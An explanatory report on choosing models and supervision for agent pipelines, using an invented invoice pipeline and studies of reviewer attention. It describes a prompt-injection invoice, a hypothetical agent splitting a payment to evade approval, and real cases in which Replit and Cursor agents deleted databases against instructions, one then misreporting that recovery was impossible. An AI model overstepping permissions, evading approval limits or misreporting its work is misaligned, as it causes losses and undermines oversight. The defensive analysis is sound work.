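# Matching Model Capability to Supervision in Agent Pipelines

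## The question and an example pipeline

An agent pipeline is a chain of AI models that pass work to one another. Each step, or node, is a model with its own instructions, tools and permissions. In a shop's complaints pipeline, for example, one node might read the customer's letter, another might look up the order, and a third might draft the reply. Someone has to choose the model for each node, and people watch some nodes much more closely than others. This raises the question of whether the nodes they watch least should run weaker models.

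The models in these chains usually work as agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. The software around the model turns its text into actions, and can hold an action back until a person approves it. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mostly described simple pipelines, in which a router passes a query to a specialist and often only one agent is active at a time. Coding tools use more complex pipelines, in which one model, the orchestrator, splits a job among subagents that work in parallel.

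The nodes can use different models. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a short text file defines each custom subagent, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists separate fields in that file for the model, the tools and the permission mode. If the model field is empty, the subagent normally uses the model that started it. Anthropic's stated reason for choosing another is to save money by giving some tasks to a cheaper model such as Haiku. The programmer Simon Willison described the same practice in December 2024, with easy tasks going to a small model and harder ones to a larger one. Neither Anthropic nor Willison mentions how closely anyone watches the node as a reason for choosing its model.

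People spread their attention unevenly for ordinary reasons. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can act faster than reviewers can read. Work in the middle of a chain also has no natural reader, so nobody sees the order lookup behind the reply to the complaint. And reviewers get tired. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which argues for fewer permission prompts, reports that users approve 97% of them. The developer site Hyrax, citing Anthropic's production data, reports that the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Part of the gap arises because most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval, while a plan offers more to disagree with. Still, users who reject 39% of plans are evidently reading them, and it is much harder to tell whether anyone reads the prompts when users reject only 3%.

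### Capability, permission, supervision and alignment

Arguments about which model belongs where tend to go wrong over the word "capability". Anthropic's documentation, for instance, puts the settings for tools and permission modes under the heading "Control subagent capabilities", though neither setting makes the model any better or worse at a task. Four properties of a node need separate names:

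- **Capability** is how difficult a task the model can complete.
- **Permission** is what its operators allow it to do, such as open a file or send money.
- **Supervision** is any human check that can stop or reverse what it does. A software filter that blocks a bad command is an automated check, and doesn't count.
- **Alignment** is how closely the things the model pursues match what its operators would accept.

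Offices routinely separate capability from permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature first. It rates what an agent can do and how much autonomy it may have on separate five-step scales, and the capability rating limits the autonomy rating. But the autonomy scale still combines permission and supervision. At its middle level, an agent may carry out a whole workflow if a person approves its actions or can undo them, or if some other safeguard limits the harm. Moving up a level brings both wider powers and fewer human checks. A company can easily change one without the other, for example by letting a node edit supplier records while the same clerk continues to read every edit.

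Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, do separate those two. One of their example agents has only a calculator as a tool but runs all day in the background without supervision. Another has many tools but often stops to ask its user for feedback. Their definitions can mislead when applied to a pipeline, however, because they measure autonomy by how little the user is involved and count another AI agent as a possible user. A subagent that clears every step with its orchestrator therefore scores low in autonomy, even if no human sees what either agent is doing.

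Alignment is harder to determine than the other three properties. Operators set permissions and supervision themselves, and they can test capability by giving the model tasks. They can only infer alignment from behaviour, and a model that behaves well while someone is checking might not do so when nobody is. The other properties don't determine alignment either. For example, removing a node's tools limits what a badly aligned model can do there but doesn't change its aims.

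### Two opposite proposals

One proposal is to use less capable models where there is less supervision. The strongest reason is that a weaker model can do less damage if its aims turn out to be bad, which matters most where nobody would step in. The Delegation Risk Framework's *The Family of "Least X" Principles*, an online design guide, calls a version of this idea the "principle of least intelligence".

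The opposite proposal is that an unwatched node needs the best model available, because nobody will correct the model's mistakes and its competence is the only protection left.

Both proposals have supporters among people who build these systems. The Delegation Risk Framework includes a sketch of two components that fits the first proposal. A code generator has high intelligence, but it cannot deploy anything and a human reviews all its output. A security checker has medium intelligence and rejects insecure code without supervision. On the other side, OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, part of the documentation for an open-source personal agent, recommends the best model tier for any bot that can run tools or touch files, because attackers find smaller models easier to steer. This rule depends on what the bot may do and what it reads, not directly on who is watching. In practice it often applies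 to unsupervised bots, since a personal agent does much of its work while its owner is doing something else.

Capability and supervision give four combinations, and all four are in everyday use.

| | People check most of what it does | People check hardly any of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model** | A coding assistant whose changes a developer reads before accepting them | An unattended job that compiles a team's daily notes |
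| **Weak model** | A form-filler that copies details from scanned documents for a clerk to confirm | A sorter that sends help-desk tickets to the right queue |

The note-compiling job comes from Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, where an engineer at a customer company has Claude Code gather material from GitHub, Slack and Jira unattended. The two proposals largely agree on the left-hand column of the table but differ on the right-hand one, where the first would move the note-compiler to a weaker model and the second would move the ticket sorter to a stronger one. The table leaves out what each node is permitted to do, which is why neither change seems urgent. A bad summary or a misrouted ticket wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The choice gets harder when the unwatched node handles money, or feeds one that does.

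### An invoice pipeline with five nodes

Take a company that pays a few hundred suppliers and runs its invoices through five nodes.

| Node | What it reads | What it can change | Who looks at its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading node**: reads incoming emails | Everything that arrives at the invoice address, with attachments | Creates an invoice record with supplier, amounts, order number and notes | Nobody, unless it can't tell what a document is and passes it to a clerk |
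| **Matching node**: matches invoices to orders | Invoice records, purchase orders, warehouse receipts | Marks each invoice as matched or mismatched | A clerk samples a few matches a month |
| **Investigating node**: investigates mismatches | Mismatched invoices, old correspondence, contracts | Writes a finding in the case file | A clerk reads the finding, rarely the search behind it |
| **Correcting node**: proposes corrections | Findings and the records they concern | Drafts a change to an invoice or supplier record | A clerk approves or rejects every draft |
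| **Paying node**: changes records or pays | Matched invoices and approved drafts | Supplier records, the ledger, the bank account | A manager approves payments above $10,000 and any new bank details; the rest go out unseen |

Invoices that match skip the investigating and correcting nodes and go straight to payment, so the clerk who carefully reads every draft correction never sees most of the invoices. The reading node's blast radius, meaning the most damage it can do before someone stops it, extends beyond a single wrong record because every later node relies on that record.

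The company is invented, but a real product already does much of the early work. The Payables Agent in Microsoft's accounting software, Business Central, monitors a mailbox, extracts the details from each PDF invoice, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice. It can also do three-way matching, which compares the invoice with the order and the record of what arrived. Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* dates that feature to version 27.3. Matching takes judgement. Microsoft notes in its release plan that services such as consulting often have no delivery record, and that some invoices carry no order reference, so the AI has to work out which order was meant.

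Microsoft's product has more human checks than the invented company's pipeline. In *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, a supervisor looks at each incoming email before the agent extracts anything from it. If the agent creates a new supplier, the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because companies usually confirm a new supplier's bank account by telephone. The agent only drafts, and *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that it never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. But the overview says Microsoft intends to make some steps optional in time, and the FAQ says users can already skip the email check for faster processing, which comes close to leaving the reading node unwatched.

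### How a node can do harm

An **honest error** is harm done by a model that tries to do the task and gets it wrong. Suppose a consultant sends a $6,000 invoice with no order number on it. The matching node pairs it with an open order for the same amount from a different project, and the paying node sends the money. Microsoft warns customers that supplier matches and account suggestions can be inaccurate, and tells them to review every draft. In a pipeline, the next node could catch the mistake, but Reid and colleagues describe how often it accepts a faulty output as valid input. Here, the paying node gets no sign that the match is wrong, and no clerk is scheduled to check it.

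A **misaligned action** is harm done by a model that pursues something its operators would not accept, including a forbidden shortcut to a goal they assigned. For example, the paying node might have instructions to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. One invoice is for $18,000, and the manager who has to approve it is on holiday. The node splits it into two payments of $9,000, and both go out without review. The supplier receives what it is owed, but the company does not know that its control over large payments has failed. If the node had split the payment because it misread the rule, that would have been an honest error. The bank statement would look the same in either case, which is one reason the two are hard to count separately.

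In a **prompt injection**, an outside attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. OpenClaw stresses that any untrusted content the agent reads can carry the instructions, so the attacker needs no access to the company's systems. Here a dishonest supplier could send a $9,000 invoice for goods that never arrived, with white text on the white page stating that the warehouse has confirmed delivery and that the invoice should count as matched. The reading node cannot pay anyone, but the attack only requires it to copy that text into the notes on the invoice record. The matching node reads the notes, and if it obeys them, the invoice goes to payment without a manager's review because it is under the limit. Microsoft tested its agent against malicious invoices of this general kind. The block on new suppliers works even when the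 model obeys the hidden instructions, but it would not stop a supplier that the company already pays.

These failures differ in how often they happen and how much they cost. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Core Concepts* illustrates this with invented numbers for an employee who can write cheques. A clerical error has a 1% chance and costs $1,000, an unauthorised payment has a 0.1% chance and costs $50,000, and fraud has a 0.01% chance and costs $500,000. Multiplying chance by cost gives an expected cost of $10 for the clerical error and $50 for each of the others, so clerical errors matter least on these figures. If the chance of a clerical error were 10%, as it might be with a much weaker model, its expected cost would be $100, as much as the other two combined.

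## Finding out how much supervision each node gets

To see how closely people supervise each node, the invoice company can record five facts: who sees the node's actions, whether they see them before or after the actions take effect, what share they see, whether they can tell a good action from a bad one, and whether anyone can undo an action. If the company matches 800 invoices a month, its record might look like this.

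| Node | Who sees the action, and when | Share seen | Can they judge it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading node** | A clerk, before a record exists, but only if the node can't identify the document | None of the invoices it accepts | Yes, from the original email | Yes, until payment |
| **Matching node** | A clerk, usually after payment | 5 matches in 800 | Yes, by comparing invoice, order and receipt | Only if the supplier refunds the money |
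| **Investigating node** | A clerk, before anyone acts on the finding | Every finding, few of the searches | Partly: a finding doesn't list the documents the node overlooked | Yes |
| **Correcting node** | A clerk, before the change | Every draft | Mostly, if the finding behind it is right | Yes, by rejecting the draft |
| **Paying node** | A manager, before payment | Payments above $10,000 and new bank details | Partly: the approval screen shows the supplier and the amount, not the match | Rarely, once the money has left |

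The matching node gets little supervision, even though a list of its reviewers would suggest otherwise. The clerk sees 5 of 800 matches, so even a clerk who never missed an error would find only about 0.6% of the wrong ones. Most of those payments have already gone out by then, so finding an error usually helps only if the supplier agrees to a refund. The manager sees large payments in time to stop them but has little to judge them by, because the mistake may be in a match that the screen doesn't show.

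### Operators, approvers and observers

Feng and colleagues describe five roles a person can have, from operator, who has the most control, to observer, who has the least. Only people count as users in the placement below.

| Role | What the person does | Where it fits in the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Runs the work and asks the agent for help | Nowhere. A clerk who investigated a mismatch alone and had a model summarise one contract would be an operator |
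| **Collaborator** | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | Nowhere. A clerk might phone the warehouse while the model searched old emails |
| **Consultant** | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, and can ask for changes | The investigating node, if the clerk can send a finding back with a question |
| **Approver** | Steps in only for obstacles, passwords and consequential actions | The correcting node, the reading node's unidentified documents, and the paying node's large payments and new bank details |
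| **Observer** | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | The matching node and the paying node's smaller payments |

The roles describe what a person may do, not how often they do it. The clerk who reads every draft correction and the manager who sees only some of the payments are both approvers. Even an observer is supposed to look at the logs, but nobody looks at the invoices that the reading node accepts, so none of the roles covers that work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. A company that relied on the levels alone could easily give the correcting and paying nodes the same rules.

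Feng and colleagues also list unsolved problems with approvers. People who have lost interest may approve without looking, and a misaligned agent could use this to win approval for increasingly risky actions. An agent may also fail to recognise which actions are important enough to bring to a person. The invoice company uses its $10,000 limit to decide this, but a node can get around the limit by splitting a payment.

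### Supervision on paper and in fact

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team of biologists and computer scientists was testing how well coding agents handle ordinary lab tasks. They conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing, and have some control over it. The products they observed mostly offered ways to intervene and neglected to help people understand the system's abilities or observe its work, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

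Agents often produce more text than their supervisors can read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their 7,230-word log would take 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the company's 800 invoices produced a log of that length, reading them all would take about 385 hours a month, the work of more than two full-time clerks.

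Watching the agents live is even harder, because the reviewer has to interpret the same material while the agent keeps acting and revising its plan. Meanwhile, a small early mistake, such as misreading a file, can grow. For example, the paying node might send the money before a clerk works out why the reading node changed a supplier's name.

Approval also becomes routine, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic studied Claude Code use when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People with at least 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study. In August 2026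 Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Experienced users still pay attention, though. According to jc-aiwiki, their rate of interrupting the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their time. But the interruption rate doesn't show how many of the harmful actions they stop.

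Some flawed work looks right to anyone who checks only the result. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed within the permitted margin. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps. The matching node could take a similar shortcut by pairing invoices with orders on the amount alone. Nearly every match in the clerk's sample would be correct, but the node could choose the wrong order when two open orders had the same total.

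A reviewer who knows the work can look for quick signs of trouble. The lab's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier. But the plot would miss another error the researcher described. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame and still produce a plausible graph. Passi and Singh's cases all come from one laboratory, so they show how a reviewer can be misled but not how often.

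*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser and shows its user the steps it takes. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them ended up with the correct answer.

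The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, which differed between formats. In the third study, a new interface built around requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, all employees of one technology company, but the result suggests that reviewers' speed and confidence are not reliable measures of how well a review screen works.

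### People check a better system less

The choice of model can change how closely people supervise it. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

Dell'Acqua tested this directly in an earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hiring 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants to interview for a job that needed mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had measured that ability, so each one had a correct answer. Every recruiter judged 44 applications, of which the last 32 counted. Some worked without AI, and the others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They knew which accuracy to expect, and they earned a bonus of up to $20 for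 accurate decisions. Recruiters with the 85% system made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% system. They also spent less time and effort on each application and selected the AI's recommended applicant more often. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how this can happen. A correct decision has a value of 1, and the effort of checking subtracts C from that value. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if the chance of error from following the AI is greater than C. Suppose C is 0.1. A reviewer who is 80% sure the AI is right will check, and in the model a check always gives the right answer. With a better AI, the reviewer is 92% sure and doesn't check, so 8% of those decisions are wrong. Real checks also miss errors, which makes the worse AI's advantage smaller than this example suggests, though Dell'Acqua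 argues that the conflict between accuracy and effort remains.

The recruiters were using advice, not supervising an agent that acts, so the result may not fully carry over. It also applies only to nodes that someone checks. A stronger model could make the clerk check the correcting node's drafts less carefully, but nobody checks the reading node's work anyway. A better model also makes fewer errors, so catching a smaller share of them won't necessarily cause more harm.

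Newer experiments involve agents, though they vary the agent's recent record and not its overall quality. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, visibly failed automatic tests in another third, and passed the tests but contained a hidden fault in the rest. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

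A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from six people. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of hidden faults before the visible failure as after it. Skill had a clearer effect. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the invoice company, this suggests choosing reviewers who know accounts over those who know the software.

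Passing difficult cases to a person along with the model's answer doesn't solve the problem either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One way of showing people the model's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. When the reading node sends a clerk a document it can't identify, it may be better to leave out the node's best guess.

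### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety that led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The contributors came from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries. Under the principle on human oversight, people should make decisions at set points, because nobody can approve every step in a long chain of actions. They should intervene more closely where an action is riskier, harder to reverse or more sensitive. They can approve actions in advance, monitor them as they happen, review them in batches or use AI to help check them. They should relax the approvals only as an agent proves reliable.

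The invoice company's $10,000 limit follows half of this advice, because it is based on the size of a payment but not on how easily the company could get the money back. A long-standing supplier will usually refund a $9,000 overpayment, but a fraudster who has just set up an account won't. The rule that a manager must approve new bank details addresses that difference.

Earning autonomy is harder to apply, because a node's track record depends on how carefully the reviewer checks its work. If the clerk rejects 1% of the correcting node's drafts, the node may be very good, or the clerk may have stopped reading closely. Relaxing the approvals makes sense in the first case but is dangerous in the second.

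Feng and colleagues propose a test that depends less on the usual reviewer. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a target score, a person gets more involved in steps, first approving or rejecting its actions, then giving advice, and so on until it reaches the target. The least involvement that gets it there sets its level of autonomy. In the certificates they propose, that level would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and working environment, so changing any of these would require a new assessment. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but the company still has to find out how many of the agent's mistakes its own staff would catch.

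### Estimating a catch rate

The most direct way to measure a node's supervision is to plant known faults among its real outputs and count how many the reviewers stop. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed one harmless permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automated checks need their own entry in the record, and one such check blocked 89% of the same commands.

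Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. The sample is large enough that chance alone leaves a range of only about 12% to 16%. A much bigger uncertainty is whether an accounts clerk looking after an employer's money would do better, and the company can reduce it only by testing its own clerks.

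For the correcting node, it could insert 30 faulty drafts among the real ones over two months, without telling the clerk which they are, and hold back any that the clerk approves. Suppose the clerk stops 21. The estimated catch rate is 21/30, or 70%. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for n faults and an observed rate p runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

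where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here that gives 52% to 83%, so the clerk might be missing anything from a sixth to nearly half of such faults. If the company planted 200 faults and saw the same rate, the range would shrink to about six points either side, but the clerk would be reading an unusual number of bad drafts.

The average can also hide a weakness. For example, 20 of the 30 drafts might contain a wrong figure, while the other 10 have correct arithmetic but a false explanation.

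| Kind of fault | Planted | Stopped | Catch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| False explanation | 10 | 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| All | 30 | 21 | 70% | 52% to 83% |

The clerk is good at spotting wrong figures and probably poor at spotting false explanations. The company should measure the two detection rates separately, since a misaligned model or a dishonest supplier is more likely to produce a convincing false explanation than a wrong figure. Testing the clerk with faults copied from past honest errors would make supervision look more effective against such a model or supplier than it is.

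The test itself can raise the rate. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Telling clerks what they missed may therefore be good training, but a rate measured just afterwards may not last. The company should plant faults sparingly, on busy afternoons as well as quiet mornings. It should also repeat the count when it changes the node's model, because the clerk may read a better model's drafts less carefully.

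## Limiting the damage each node can do

A clerk who catches 70% of faulty drafts lets 30% through, and where nobody checks, they all get through, so the company also has to limit the harm each node can do. A node's blast radius depends on what it can read, change, spend and send, and on what it can get other agents to do. It also depends on how fast the node acts and how much of the damage anyone can undo. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton (2026), estimates this quickly by multiplying scope (whether the agent can reach one file or the whole organisation) by severity (whether the result would be an annoyance, a data leak or a serious incident).

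### Cutting the permissions of two invoice nodes

Suppose the company set up its pipeline in a hurry. The reading node's login opens every mailbox in the company. The paying node has instructions to wait for a manager's approval before it pays more than $10,000 or uses new bank details, but its bank login would let it do either without approval. The table compares these permissions with a narrower set.

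| | Reading node, before | Reading node, after | Paying node, before | Paying node, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read** | All company email | The invoice inbox | Ledger, supplier records, bank account | Matched invoices and approved drafts |
| **Change** | Any part of an invoice record | Supplier, amount and order number on new records | Any supplier record or ledger entry | Only what an approved draft specifies, plus new ledger entries |
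| **Spend** | Nothing | Nothing | The full balance, $400,000 | $10,000 a payment, $60,000 a day |
| **Send** | Email to anyone | Nothing | Money to any account | Money to accounts on the manager's list |
| **Delegate** | Free-text notes that later nodes read | No notes | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Undo** | Nobody can recall a sent email | A clerk can delete a false record until payment | Rarely | The manager can cancel a payment for 24 hours |

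The daily limit is high enough for a busy day. The company normally pays about 40 invoices a day, which comes to about $40,000 if they average $1,000. The manager now releases larger payments at the bank, so they don't count towards the limit.

A limit on each payment gives little protection by itself because the node acts so quickly. If the bank allowed $10,000 at a time and the node sent a payment every ten seconds, it could empty the account in under seven minutes. The daily limit caps the loss at $60,000 for each day that nobody notices, so a company that checks its account only every five working days risks $300,000.

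Before the change, an email with hidden instructions could have made the reading node forward the company's contracts to a stranger. After the change, the node can still create a false invoice record, but any wrong payment that results must fall within the paying node's limits. Tightening permissions at the end of the pipeline therefore also reduces the damage earlier nodes can do.

### Two deleted databases

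In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. The agent had direct access to the app's database and, according to SaaStr, the team never realised that this database held both development and live data. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. On the ninth day, after some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Lemkin restored the data himself, according to Fortune (2025).

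The Stack reported that the agent ran on a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, then Anthropic's newest models. Using a weaker model would probably not have prevented the deletion. Deleting a database takes one short command, the agent already had the access to run it, and there is no obvious reason a less capable model would have respected the freeze more reliably. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so it is hard to say more about why the agent did it.

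Replit responded by changing what the agent could access. It separated development databases from live ones, improved the restore function and began work on a planning-only mode. In February 2026, it let the agent query live databases again, but only to read them (Replit, 2026).

The other deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder described it in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software send commands to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to the company's entire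 account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume. In nine seconds, PocketOS lost its live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

The most recent backup stored elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. On Monday, Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*).

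It is less clear whether a weaker model would have changed this outcome. Crane stressed that PocketOS was using the best model on the market, to head off the reply that it should have used a better one. A weaker model might have stopped at the credential problem or never found the token. It might also have found the token and made the same mistake, since the deletion again took only one command. According to the agent's later explanation, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That would be an honest error, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Using a token meant for something else to run a destructive command, despite a rule forbidding such commands, looks more like a misaligned action.

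A token that could only change domains would have stopped any model from making the deletion. Crane complained that Railway offered no such limits. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. But the tokens described there mostly restrict access by workspace, project or environment, not by type of action. Changing a live service's domain may well require access to the live project, so even the recommended token might have allowed the deletion. A delay would have been surer protection. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but commands sent through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to API deletions and for backups.

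### Controls outside the model

Both agents took actions that their written instructions prohibited. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". A control outside the model blocks a prohibited action even if the model ignores its instructions.

Under the security rule of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task needs. For credentials, that means a key that works for one task and expires soon afterwards, so that an agent can't do much with one it finds in an old file. It is safer still if the agent never holds the key. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the agent runs on an isolated temporary computer, and a program outside that computer adds the credentials to the agent's requests. The paying node could likewise send its payment requests to a small program that holds the bank login and checks the amount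 and the payee.

A sandbox also needs limits on where it can send data. Clinton calls a list of approved destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because an attacker who takes over the agent still has to get the data out. The list wouldn't stop the dishonest supplier in the invoice example, though, because that attack relies on a payment the company is supposed to be able to make.

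Read-only access is a sensible default for any node whose job is to find things out, such as the investigating node. If a node has to write, an administrator can still block particular actions, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them, or by removing the delete command. Clinton warns that this works less well for agents that control a browser or a command line, since they may be able to delete the same data another way. Giving an agent a fixed set of tools rules out other actions, but the agent can still misuse the tools it has. Abdelwahab overlooks this in describing Railway's newer connection for agents, which offers a fixed set and supposedly makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

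A node can get around a limit on individual payments by splitting an invoice, so the limit has to apply to the total paid to each supplier. For example, the bank could add up everything the company pays a supplier in a week and check with the manager once the total passes $10,000.

A delay only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane knew about the deletion almost at once, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. Nobody would notice a wrong $6,000 payment that quickly. The company could add an automated check to its 24-hour payment queue that alerts the manager to duplicate invoices or unusual amounts.

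The few actions that nobody can reverse need a person's approval most. The company should keep these actions rare, because reviewers often approve routine prompts without reading them. The person also has to give approval through a channel the agent can't access. Crane suggests a text message or an email, but an email would be a poor choice if the agent can read the approver's inbox.

### The argument for putting safety outside the model

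Li and Zhao (2026) defend a stronger version of this position in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, arguing that no amount of training can make a model's actions safe. Their argument starts from a difference between text and actions. Instructions for building a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise and refuse such requests. But a command to delete a user's account is harmful only if nobody with the right to authorise it has done so. In their notation, an action *a* uses authority auth(*a*), the user has granted authority *A*, and the action goes too far when auth(*a*) is not contained in *A*. Li and Zhao say the model never sees *A*, so it can't learn to stay within it. They propose that software outside the model should hold a record of *A*, check each action against it, and then allow the action, narrow it or pass it to a person.

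They support this with three lines of evidence, all from studies they co-wrote. One is that models trained to reject prompt injections learned to react to wording instead of intent. A single word associated with attacks raised the rate of mistaken refusals by up to 50%, and the models rejected harmless reasoning up to 90% of the time when it came late in the text.

The same training did more damage in agents that work in several steps. The trained models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the untrained model. They were also more vulnerable to attacks that avoided suspicious words. When a hidden instruction described deleting a user's account as a software test, the untrained model refused, but a trained one carried out such attacks 78% of the time.

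The remaining evidence concerns models without this training. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading models to choose among 20 skills, which are written procedures for tasks such as handling email or files. Often several skills could do the job, but some were more powerful than others. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed on 35.5% of requests, nearly always by choosing a more powerful skill than it needed. When models also had to choose tools, none got both choices exactly right on more than 14.3% of requests. Convenience may be part of the reason, since a narrow tool might need a folder name while a broad one searches the whole account without it. However, the tool test counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as a failure, even if the tool was no more powerful.

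The evidence suggests that training can teach a model some restraint, but not enough to replace checks outside the model. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 tasks with six tools each. All six tools could do the job, but three had more power than it required, and the other three returned a temporary error the first time the agent used them. In 64.9% of tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used an overpowered tool before trying all the narrower ones. Training that rewarded narrow tools reduced this to 27.0%. General training to refuse harmful requests was much less useful. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% and raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. A node that makes payments and overreaches in 27% of cases would still need a bank that refuses payments it shouldn't make.

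Missing information doesn't explain the Replit deletion either. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times that it had no permission to make changes, and it made them anyway. Li and Zhao's remedy would have worked there, even though their diagnosis doesn't fit. They acknowledge that the remedy has limits, including that it is hard to write down *A* for an open-ended task and to decide how much of it a subagent should inherit. For the paying node, software can easily check that a payee is on the manager's list, but it needs a reliable warehouse record to check that the goods on the invoice arrived.

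### Where the model still makes a difference

If the permissions hold, they cap the damage whatever model the company uses. The node that makes payments can lose up to $60,000 a day with either the cheapest model or the most capable one. Choosing a weaker model to limit the damage therefore makes sense only if the permissions have gaps or allow too much.

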